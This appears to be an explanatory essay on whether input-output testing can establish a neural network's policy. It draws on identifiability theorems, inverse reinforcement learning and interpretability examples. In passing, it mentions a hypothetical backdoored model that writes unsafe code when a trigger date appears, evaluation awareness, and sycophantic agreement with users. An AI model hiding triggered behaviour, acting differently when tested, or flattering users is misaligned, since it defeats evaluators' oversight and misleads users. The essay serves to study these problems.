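# Whether behavioural testing alone can establish a neural network's policy

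## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a large set of numbers, and training, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. The network's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action it could take in each situation it could encounter. Nobody writes that rule down when they build a network, so people who need to know it, such as a company deciding whether to release a chatbot or a regulator checking the company's claims, have to find it out afterwards. They mostly do this by testing, which means feeding the network inputs and looking at its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether testing could ever be enough to establish the policy.

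One side argues that a network is a mathematical function, and that a function is nothing more than its pairing of inputs with outputs. On this view, anyone who had the output for every input would have the whole policy, and how the network computes those outputs would be an engineering detail. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who advocate looking inside networks, describe them as deterministic functions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

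The other side starts from the fact that testers never have a large model's output for every input. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of twenty tokens, so a billion test prompts would cover almost none of them. According to this side, one has to know how the network computes to say what it will do on the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that whether good test results carry over to real use depends on the mechanism inside the network, which test results cannot identify.

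The two arguments are partly about different things. The first assumes a complete input-output record, meaning a table with an entry for every possible input. The second concerns the very incomplete records people collect in practice.

There is also a practical objection to examining a network's internals, which does not depend on any view about functions. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of work on networks' internals have failed to give insight into what AI systems do. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is, in general, to run it in the environment in question. If that is right, testing could be the best method available and still fail to establish a policy.

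### How a language model produces text

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay the same for every input unless someone trains the network further. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they depend on the input.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block, illustrates both weights and activations. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the weights are 2 and −4 and the constant is −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so it outputs 0. The 2 and the −4 are weights, and so, loosely, is the constant, since training sets it too. The outputs 1 and 0 are activations. Without the cut-off at zero or something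 like it, a stack of layers of these units would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding, however many layers there were.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that alternates blocks of units like these with attention heads. The original transformer used ReLU, but as Barez and colleagues note, newer models such as Llama 3 use more elaborate units. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in those proportions. When researchers say that a head "attends" to a word, they mean that the proportion for that word is large. These proportions are usually called attention weights, which is an unfortunate name because they are activations, computed afresh for each input.

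At the end, the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software called the decoder then picks a token, usually by a random draw with those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The whole calculation runs again on the lengthened text for each new token, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds.

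Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives next-word probabilities for the opening "The dog chased" of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 would produce these probabilities. The user can set a "temperature", and the decoder divides the scores by it before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, which makes "cat" much more likely even though the network's weights have not changed. A language model's policy is therefore a property of the network together with its sampling settings, and anyone making a claim about the policy should state those settings.

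### Policies and behavioural equivalence

The usual notation for a policy is π(a | h), the probability of output *a* given history *h*. The history is everything that the model has received and produced so far. In Krishnamurthy's example, two lines of the policy read:

π(cat | The dog chased) = 0.659

π(ball | The dog chased) = 0.242

A full policy has a line like this for every history and every possible output. An output can be a single token, a whole reply, or an action such as deleting a file. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a longer output. If a full stop followed "The dog chased cat" with a made-up probability of 0.5, the model would continue "The dog chased" with "cat" and a full stop about 33% of the time (0.659 × 0.5).

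*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses nearly the same notation, π(a | h, z), where *z* is any further information the model has when it acts, such as a sign that it is being tested. A language model gets such signs through its input, so the shorter notation can include them in *h*.

Two networks are behaviourally equivalent on a stated set of inputs if they give the same outputs, or the same output probabilities, on every input in the set. Equivalence on ten thousand test prompts is a weaker claim than equivalence on every possible input, which would mean that the two networks have the same policy. Santos-Grueiro defines equivalence relative to a particular test protocol. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under the protocol if they assign the same probability to every set of results it could yield. He states explicitly that equivalence under one protocol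 implies nothing about inputs outside it.

### Testing from outside and explaining from inside

Behavioural evaluation means judging a model only from its outputs on chosen inputs. Familiar examples are benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's outputs by the computation that its weights and activations carry out. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the network's internals and to support claims about cause and effect, typically through interventions in which a researcher switches off a component, or replaces its activations with those from another input, and sees how the output changes. Mechanistic researchers therefore study outputs too, but unlike behavioural evaluators, they also examine and change the network's internals.

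An evaluator's access to a model is separate from the method used to test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its output, which sometimes includes the reasoning it writes before an answer. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients (which measure how the output would shift if a number inside the network changed slightly) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access falls in between and covers a few internals, such as token probabilities. An evaluator with white-box access may still run only behavioural tests, but one with black-box access cannot intervene on activations.

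Where the line between black-box and grey-box access falls affects how an evaluator can establish a policy. Under strict black-box access, she never sees the figure 0.659. She sees "cat" on one run and "ball" on another, and has to estimate the probabilities by running the network many times. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often limit outside evaluators to this level of access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

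### Induction heads, defined twice

The contrast between outside and inside also applies to how terms are defined. The researcher Lawrence Chan separates behavioural definitions, which group things by what an observer can see them do, from mechanistic definitions, which group them by how they work. One of his examples is fire, which people once wrongly defined mechanistically as the escape of a substance called phlogiston, even though the behavioural definition, "the hot, orange thing one can cook with", was already correct. Behavioural definitions are easier to check and can be correct even when nobody knows the mechanism. A correct mechanistic definition takes more work but predicts more.

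His main example from machine learning is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to come next. Researchers at Anthropic first described such heads in very small transformers, with two layers of attention heads and no other layers, where they could trace the mechanism in the weights. The mechanism uses two heads. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before it. The second head, at the new "Marie", attends to the position whose recorded predecessor matches, which is the position of "Curie", and raises the score of the token there.

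That is a mechanistic definition. The same analysis of weights is much harder in larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a behavioural one. The test repeats a sequence of random tokens and counts a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens have no meaning or grammar, so only the repetition helps with prediction. The definition concerns the behaviour of the head, not of the network, and measuring what a head attends to requires access to the network's internals.

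The test is still in use. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies a version of it to all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven pass both parts.

Any head with the two-head mechanism will pass the test, but heads without it can pass too. Alexandre Variengien points out in *some common confusion about induction heads* that the mechanism is only the simplest way to get the behaviour. For instance, a head could match a run of several earlier tokens instead of one.

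Passing also does not show what a head does on ordinary text. Variengien mentions four heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that score in the top tenth on both measures. Given a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", two of them copy the name "Mary" into the output. The other two affect the answer indirectly, through further heads that feed into the first two. Testing on random tokens could not have revealed this difference. He suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on repetition when a random sequence offers nothing else to work with. The test also misses some heads that depend heavily on distant context. He and his colleagues found heads of this kind in the same model that score low on it.

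Saanum (2025) offers perhaps the clearest example. In the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, when a token has occurred several times before with different successors, some induction heads attend to the most recent successor and others to the first. Some also take into account what came before the token. In a random sequence repeated once, hardly any token has more than one earlier occurrence, so the first and most recent successors are the same token. Heads that follow different rules are therefore behaviourally equivalent on these sequences, but not on a set that also includes sequences where tokens recur with different successors.

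Chan and Variengien both wrote because they kept meeting people who treated the two definitions as the same and believed, because of the behavioural test, that researchers understood the mechanism in large models.

### Three questions in one

Much the same confusion can arise about whole networks, because "what is this network's policy?" is easily mistaken for two other questions. The three need separate treatment, since input-output evidence may answer one and not another. For example, a model may tend to agree with its users' opinions, including mistaken ones.

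The question about policy itself is what the network outputs on every input. For the agreeable model, an answer would give the probability that it agrees in each possible conversation, for every opinion, phrasing and kind of user.

Explaining what algorithm produces a network's outputs means describing the algorithm's steps. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identifies ten "opinion heads" in the Llama model that carry the user's opinion towards the answer. None of the ten passes the induction-head test, so the model is not simply repeating the user's words through these heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. From here on, "faithful explanation" without qualification means the second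 kind.

What goal, if any, do the outputs serve? The model's agreement may serve to win the user's approval or keep the conversation going, or it may be only a habit picked up because agreeable replies scored well in training. A network can have a policy, and an algorithm that carries it out, without having a goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated the goal of a computation from its algorithm and its physical implementation. His scheme only partly matches the division used here. Marr's "goal" is the task that a piece of machinery performs, such as adding up prices in the case of a cash register, which has no aims of its own. People who worry about the goals of AI systems usually mean something stronger, an aim that the system would pursue by other means if the first ones failed.

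## What a complete input-output record would settle

Suppose a tester had a complete input-output record for a language model whose weights and sampling settings were fixed. The record would give the exact probability of every output for every history the model could receive. Nobody could collect such a record for a large model, but imagining one helps separate the problems caused by missing data from those that would remain even with complete data.

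The record would settle the policy by definition, because the probabilities it lists are all that a policy consists of.

A complete record removes the usual worries about testing. Suppose a model writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain date. The date is a trigger, an input feature that sharply changes the model's behaviour. The record includes prompts with that date, so it also includes the unsafe code. Evaluation awareness, where a model's behaviour depends on signs of a test, is covered too, because the record includes inputs with and without those signs.

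Mechanistic interpretability could therefore add nothing about what the network outputs. An account of the internals that predicted a different output from the one in the record would be wrong, and one that predicted the same output would teach the tester nothing new about the policy. But the record would be far too long to read, so knowing the mechanism could still save her a lot of work if it helped her find the entries with unsafe code that the record already contained.

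Many people still feel that such a record would leave out something important. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosophy of mind.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

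Block imagines a team of programmers who consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of such strings is finite. The programmers keep the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense, perhaps by writing that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these strings. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

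The machine replies sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence of his own intelligence. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, even for two systems that would respond identically to every possible input.

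One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that it might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Another objection is that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length, and he answers that people eventually die too.

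Whether or not Block is right about intelligence, his argument is not evidence that a complete record would leave the policy undetermined. In one variant, the programmers work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, so the machine and the aunt have the same conversational policy. Block argues that only the aunt is intelligent, and his example depends on their policies being the same.

The machine's policy is easy to calculate from its list of stored strings. If ten of the strings begin with "Hello" and four of those continue with "Who is this?", then π(Who is this? | Hello) = 0.4. The same calculation gives every other probability. Opening the machine would reveal the list and a simple search program.

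### When a program is too short to be a lookup table

Block's machine is a lookup table, a program that stores each input with its output and computes nothing else. Testing alone cannot rule out that a system is a lookup table, because a table can reproduce any finite set of results. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) points out that testing can rule this out if the tester also knows the program's length. A table gets longer with every pair it stores, while a program that adds 1 to its input stays the same length however many inputs are tested. If the program is shorter than any table that could hold all the tested pairs, it is not a lookup table.

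To make this exact, Harwood works out how small a table could be. He lets it store each input and output as a compressed codeword, with a small separate program to decode the codewords. Nothing marks where one codeword ends and the next begins, so the boundaries must be clear from the codewords alone, which limits how many can be short. If codeword *i* is *lᵢ* bits long, the sum of 2^(−*lᵢ*) over all distinct codewords can be at most 1. A one-bit codeword contributes 1/2 to this sum and a two-bit codeword 1/4.

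The table is smallest if the commonest entries get the shortest codewords. Suppose that the table has *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and that a particular string fills *nᵢ* of them. The best length for its codeword is log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) bits, which gives a total of:

L_min = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) = *m* · H(P)

Here H(P) is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits each one needs. For example, a table with four different inputs and two outputs that occur twice each has eight entries. Each input needs log₂(8/1) = 3 bits and each output entry needs log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, for a total of 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 20 bits. If the four outputs were all different from each other and from the inputs, the total would be 24 bits. A tester can therefore rule out a table faster by picking inputs expected to give varied outputs.

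Harwood's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. The program in the box is a million bits long, and the tester chooses inputs so that no string occurs twice among the inputs and outputs. A table of *m* such strings then takes at least *m* log₂ *m* bits, which reaches a million when *m* is about 63,000. Half of those strings are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. A real table would be longer, because the bound leaves out the programs for searching and decoding.

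This does not prove that the box adds a thousand zeros to every input, since some other function could give the same results on the inputs tested. The bound also applies only to pure tables. Commenters on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* pointed out that a program can process the input first and then look up the result. For example, it could square the last digit of a number by finding that digit and looking up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function, since it works for every input. He agrees with one commenter that ruling out any use of a table would depend on the number of different outputs.

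Another commenter asked why this matters, arguing that for most practical purposes computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, unless one cares about side effects such as heat or possible consciousness. Harwood replied with an example of two AIs that perform equally well in training, one by computing the best strategy and the other by looking it up. He thought that knowing which was which would help predict what they did in other environments. The commenter answered that if the AIs behaved differently there, their inputs and outputs were not really identical.

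Harwood accepted this, writing that there is not much of an interesting difference between two programs that agree on every conceivable input. He had in mind finite programs that can receive more inputs than they could store, such as language models. A table the size of such a program must give the wrong output for some input, so it helps to know whether the program is a table. The commenter still thought that testing could cover enough inputs that the distinction would matter little in practice, and that it is more useful to know which algorithm a program uses than whether it is a table. They eventually agreed that they had no substantive disagreement.

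Block would presumably object to the word "interesting", since for him the difference decides whether a system is intelligent at all. But he and Harwood could agree about the outputs. Knowing how a program works helps predict its outputs only where the record has gaps.

### Why a complete policy leaves goals open

Even a complete input-output record can leave a system's goal open, which is surprising because people normally infer goals from behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives points for each step the agent takes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more points. Many reward functions fit the same policy, which the paper identifies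 as a key difficulty even when the observer knows the entire policy.

A cleaning robot works in a flat where the kitchen, the hall and the charging dock are in a row. At each step, it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. Its policy is to go from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the dock, and then stay there. This policy is optimal if the robot gets a point for every step that ends at the dock. It is also optimal if the robot loses two points for every step that ends in the kitchen and one for every step that ends in the hall, or if it gets a point each time it makes the move its policy prescribes. If every step earns zero points, any policy is optimal, including this one.

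Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much a policy leaves open. A quantity is partially identifiable if even unlimited data only narrows it down to a set of possibilities. For an optimal policy, their result amounts to a recipe for building reward functions that fit. Suppose that points count half as much with each step of delay. Assign any number to each place, such as 4 to the kitchen, 2 to the hall and 8 to the dock. For each move in the policy, set the reward to the number for the place where the robot starts minus half the number for the place where it ends up:

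- Kitchen to hall: 4 − 1 = 3
- Hall to dock: 2 − 4 = −2
- Staying at the dock: 8 − 4 = 4

Every other move then gets a reward low enough to make it a worse choice, such as −1. This robot loses two points whenever it enters the dock, but going there is still its best plan because it earns four points for each step it stays. Any other three numbers would work if the remaining rewards were low enough. This method can produce every reward function that makes these moves, and only these, the best ones.

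A policy with probabilities provides more information about the reward function. Suppose an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it sometimes makes mistakes but makes serious ones less often. In one standard model, its action probabilities come from a softmax over the long-run value of each action, just as a language model's token probabilities come from a softmax over token scores. How often the agent chooses each action then shows how much worse one is than another. But Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact probabilities do not determine a unique reward function.

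One reason is a change to the rewards called potential shaping. Give each state *s* (each place, in the robot's case) a number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for every step from *s* to *s′* as follows:

R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *a* is the action and γ is the discount, which was a half in the robot example. The agent gains a bonus when it arrives in a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which no later choice can affect, so the agent has no reason to change any of its probabilities. If an action's outcome is partly random, the rewards for individual outcomes can also change, as long as their average stays the same.

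Often this does not matter because, as Skalse and colleagues note, any reward function that makes the same policies optimal will do if the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment. It matters when someone uses the inferred reward function in an environment where actions have different effects, such as when moving from a simulation to the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit perfectly in the first environment and still give arbitrary average rewards in the second, for every action whose effects have changed. This strong result depends on letting the reward for an action vary with where the action leads.

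Watching the agent in more environments can rule out some reward functions. Suppose someone locks the door to the dock while the robot is in the kitchen. If the robot only earns points at the dock, it has no reason to move. If it loses more points in the kitchen than in the hall, it should go to the hall. An optimal robot that stayed in the kitchen could not have the second reward function. A complete record would already include cases like this, provided the robot could meet them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, for a class of noisy agents, behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discounts can resolve the ambiguity.

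These results suggest that a complete policy could determine the agent's goal, provided the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which includes the agent's biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the policy π perfectly, but any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits it.

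"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner (a rule that turns a reward function into a policy). The proof is one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. A robot might therefore want nothing and follow a fixed routine. It might want to make exactly the moves it makes, and always choose the move with the highest immediate reward. Or it might want to avoid those moves but always choose the worst option. A robot that wants to reach its dock and plans perfectly also has the same policy as one that wants to avoid the dock and plans as badly as possible. Watching the robot in more environments does not help, because these alternatives fit its behaviour there too.

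Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three odd pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the odd pairs need only a few more instructions than that, which makes them among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little extra code, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

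They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable for human behaviour is more complex than these odd ones. This argument is weaker, because they call it a conjecture and a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, or about which goals are likely, and cannot get them from observation alone. They wrote about humans, but the formal argument applies to any agent with a policy, including a neural network.

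### Measuring goals from outside and inside

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises both inferring a network's goal from its behaviour and looking for it inside the network.

Rajcic and Søgaard examine a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour matches what one would predict if it were optimising for a given goal. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps moving towards some cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. The mouse would get there even by wandering at random, so its behaviour cannot show whether it was aiming for the black hole. How the measure treats this case depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

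A deeper problem is how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More tests, such as swapping the cheese for other food, could distinguish some of these goals, but after each test the goal could still be described more precisely.

One objection to identifying goals mechanistically is that different systems could pursue the same goal through completely different internal states, so there may be no common sign to look for. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may be finding cheese, even though nothing inside it represents cheese.

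They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, though they accept that the choice of classifier may explain the result. It is weak evidence about goals in any case, because sorting points into two groups is a goal only in the sense of a task, and the classifiers were given the weights but not the activations. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have shown easily which task each had learned, so testing behaviour may have worked better here.

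Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property that anyone could measure, and that measurements of it only reflect how well a researcher's model fits the system. Their examples don't require so strong a conclusion. A robot that compares possible moves by the points they would earn works differently inside from one that follows a fixed routine, even if their policies are identical. A researcher could tell the two apart with evidence about their mechanisms, but not with a complete input-output record. The evidence about mechanisms might still leave open how best to describe the first robot's goal.

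## Whether the function fixes the weights or the algorithm

Two robots can share a policy and work differently inside, so a complete input-output record cannot reveal the mechanism of every possible system. Neural networks might be an exception, because training changes only a network's weights and leaves its layout of units fixed. If only one set of weights produced a given function, the complete record would reveal the network's internals.

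A network's function does not uniquely determine its weights. For example, two networks can each have one input, *x*, and one ReLU unit. The first has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it computes 3·relu(2*x*). The second has an incoming weight of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1, so it computes 1·relu(6*x*). Both output 6*x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so they behave identically on every input.

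Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any unit in a ReLU network by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. The number must be positive because a negative one would make the unit switch on for the wrong inputs. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries, and they call a network's weights identifiable if the function determines them except for these symmetries. A surprising number of networks have identifiable weights.

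### When the function fixes the weights

The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved the first theorem of this kind for networks with several layers in 1994. His networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, where others use the ReLU. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, set out his conditions:

- No unit's constant is zero, and no two units in a layer have constants of the same size, ignoring signs.
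- No weight is zero, so every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.
- If one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction *p*/*q* of whole numbers with *q* between 1 and 100*D*², where *D* is the number of units in that next layer.

Under these conditions, the function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and bias, apart from the order of the units and some signs. The signs are undetermined because tanh(−*t*) = −tanh(*t*), so flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Fefferman proves the result by extending the function to complex numbers, where tanh goes to infinity at certain points, and deducing the network's structure from the pattern of those points.

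Weights drawn at random from a continuous range meet all three conditions with probability 1. But Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that practitioners would hardly call such networks typical, since one missing connection or one constant of zero breaks the conditions.

One unit can compute the function 3·relu(2*x*), and so can two units, as relu(2*x*) + 2·relu(2*x*) or as 100·relu(2*x*) − 97·relu(2*x*). When two units have the same incoming weights and the same constant, the function fixes only the total of their outgoing weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei call such units clones, and any theorem that the function fixes the weights has to exclude them. They also constructed activation functions (the rules, such as the ReLU or tanh, that units apply to their totals) for which excluding clones is enough. These functions can be arbitrarily close to tanh, but they don't include tanh itself. In a second paper,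 *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020), they worked out how all the tanh networks that share a function are related, which settled a problem that Fefferman had left open.

Coming close is not enough because small differences between activation functions matter a great deal here. Take a clipped ReLU, which outputs *t* between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. It satisfies

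clip(*t*) = ½ clip(2*t*) + ½ clip(2*t* − 1)

At *t* = 0.75, for example, the right-hand side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. Two units that are not clones can therefore replace one, another two can replace one of those, and so on indefinitely, so infinitely many networks of different sizes compute the same function. To get around this, a theorem must either assume the architecture (the number of layers and of units in each) or exclude anything that lets a network grow without changing its outputs.

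*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) proves that if two ReLU networks have the same architecture, meet certain conditions and give the same outputs on the observed inputs, their weights are the same up to reordering and rescaling. The architecture, meaning the layers and the number of units in each, is assumed rather than inferred from the outputs. No hidden layer may be wider than the layer before it, and no unit's incoming weights may be a linear combination of those of the other units in its layer. Every unit must switch between off and on somewhere among the observed inputs, and the switch must affect the network's output. The switches of later layers must also be distinguishable from those of the first.

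In one of their examples, the networks relu(relu(*x* + 1) − 2) and relu(relu(*x* + 5) − 6) have different weights but both compute relu(*x* − 1). The first unit switches on at *x* = −1 in one network and at *x* = −5 in the other, but the second unit outputs zero at both points, so neither switch affects the output.

The theorem requires exact outputs only throughout a patch of the input space. If two networks agree on the patch, and every unit switches somewhere inside it, they must agree everywhere. Without the switching condition, networks can agree on the patch and differ elsewhere. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give the example relu(*x* + *a*) − *a*, which outputs exactly *x* for every input from 1 upwards, whatever positive number *a* is. At *x* = −50, the network with *a* = 5 outputs −5 and the one with *a* = 100 outputs −50. The condition also excludes networks with a unit that responds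 only to a trigger outside the patch. To check that the condition holds, a tester would have to look at the weights.

A patch also contains infinitely many inputs, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of no theorem showing that a finite set of inputs determines the weights of a deep ReLU network, except among networks whose weights are already close to the right ones. They also cite a proof that nearly equal outputs need not mean nearly equal weights: for almost any architecture, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink towards zero everywhere while their weights grow without limit, whichever weights are chosen to represent the same functions.

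### Recovering weights with queries

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into a working procedure for small networks that relies on the kinks in a ReLU network's output. For instance, the output of 3·relu(2*x* − 4) is flat up to *x* = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the kink gives the constant divided by the incoming weight, −4/2 = −2. The change in slope gives the product of the two weights, 6. The output doesn't determine the 2 and the 3 separately, because of the rescaling symmetry.

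With two inputs, the kinks of a first-layer unit form a straight line. The kinks of a unit in a later layer form a line that bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit, and the weight between the two units can be inferred from the size of the bend. The procedure queries the network along random lines to find kinks, fits a straight line to the boundary near each one, and checks whether the kinks continue along that line far away. If they do, the boundary belongs to the first layer. Once that layer is known, the procedure moves on to the next.

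Rolnick and Körding tried this on untrained networks, on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and on networks trained to memorise a thousand random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors. The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of units in the first layer. The method sometimes missed a few second-layer weights, some of which no procedure could have found. If two units are never on together, for example, the weight between them has no effect on the network's output.

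The procedure fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs. This seriously limits its use on a chatbot under strict black-box access, where the outputs are random draws. Tokens are another obstacle, because a user can enter "cat" or "ball" but nothing in between. There is therefore no line of inputs along which to look for a kink, and no patch of the kind that the ReLU theorem requires. Transformers also contain attention heads, which multiply activations together, and none of the theorems above covers them.

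### From weights to algorithms

Someone who recovered all the weights of a large model would still have to investigate how it works, as companies with full access to their own models' weights do. The weights determine the algorithm in the sense that one can run the network and watch every step, but they do not describe the algorithm in terms that would help anyone predict what the network will do without running it.

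If a theorem shows that a function fixes a network's weights up to reordering and rescaling, the function also fixes every feature of the algorithm that those changes leave alone. Two networks covered by the same theorem therefore can't agree on every output while using really different methods. The best-known example of networks that solve the same problem by different methods is more consistent with this than people often suppose.

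In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add the two angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying activations, which attention makes possible.

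When researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, they found that the network used a method they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, those of pairs that add up to 2 lie on another, and so on. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute, since |*t*| = relu(*t*) + relu(−*t*).

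Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, but their full outputs differ. For inputs *a* and *b*, the two algorithms give a possible answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, which is 30° on an ordinary dial. The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 6 + 7 = 1 on the dial, the right answer gets a score of 1 from the Clock and 0.97 from the Pizza. For 3 + 10 = 1, it gets 1 from the Clock and 0.26 from the Pizza. For 1 + 7, the halfway point is the centre of the dial, so every answer gets a Pizza score of 0 and the right one can't be distinguished from the rest. The trained networks avoid this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle,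 its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

Multiplying every score by 0.26 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to nearly 4. The two algorithms therefore have the same most likely answer but give it different probabilities. Networks of the two kinds have the same policy if the decoder always picks the top answer, but different policies if it samples from the probabilities.

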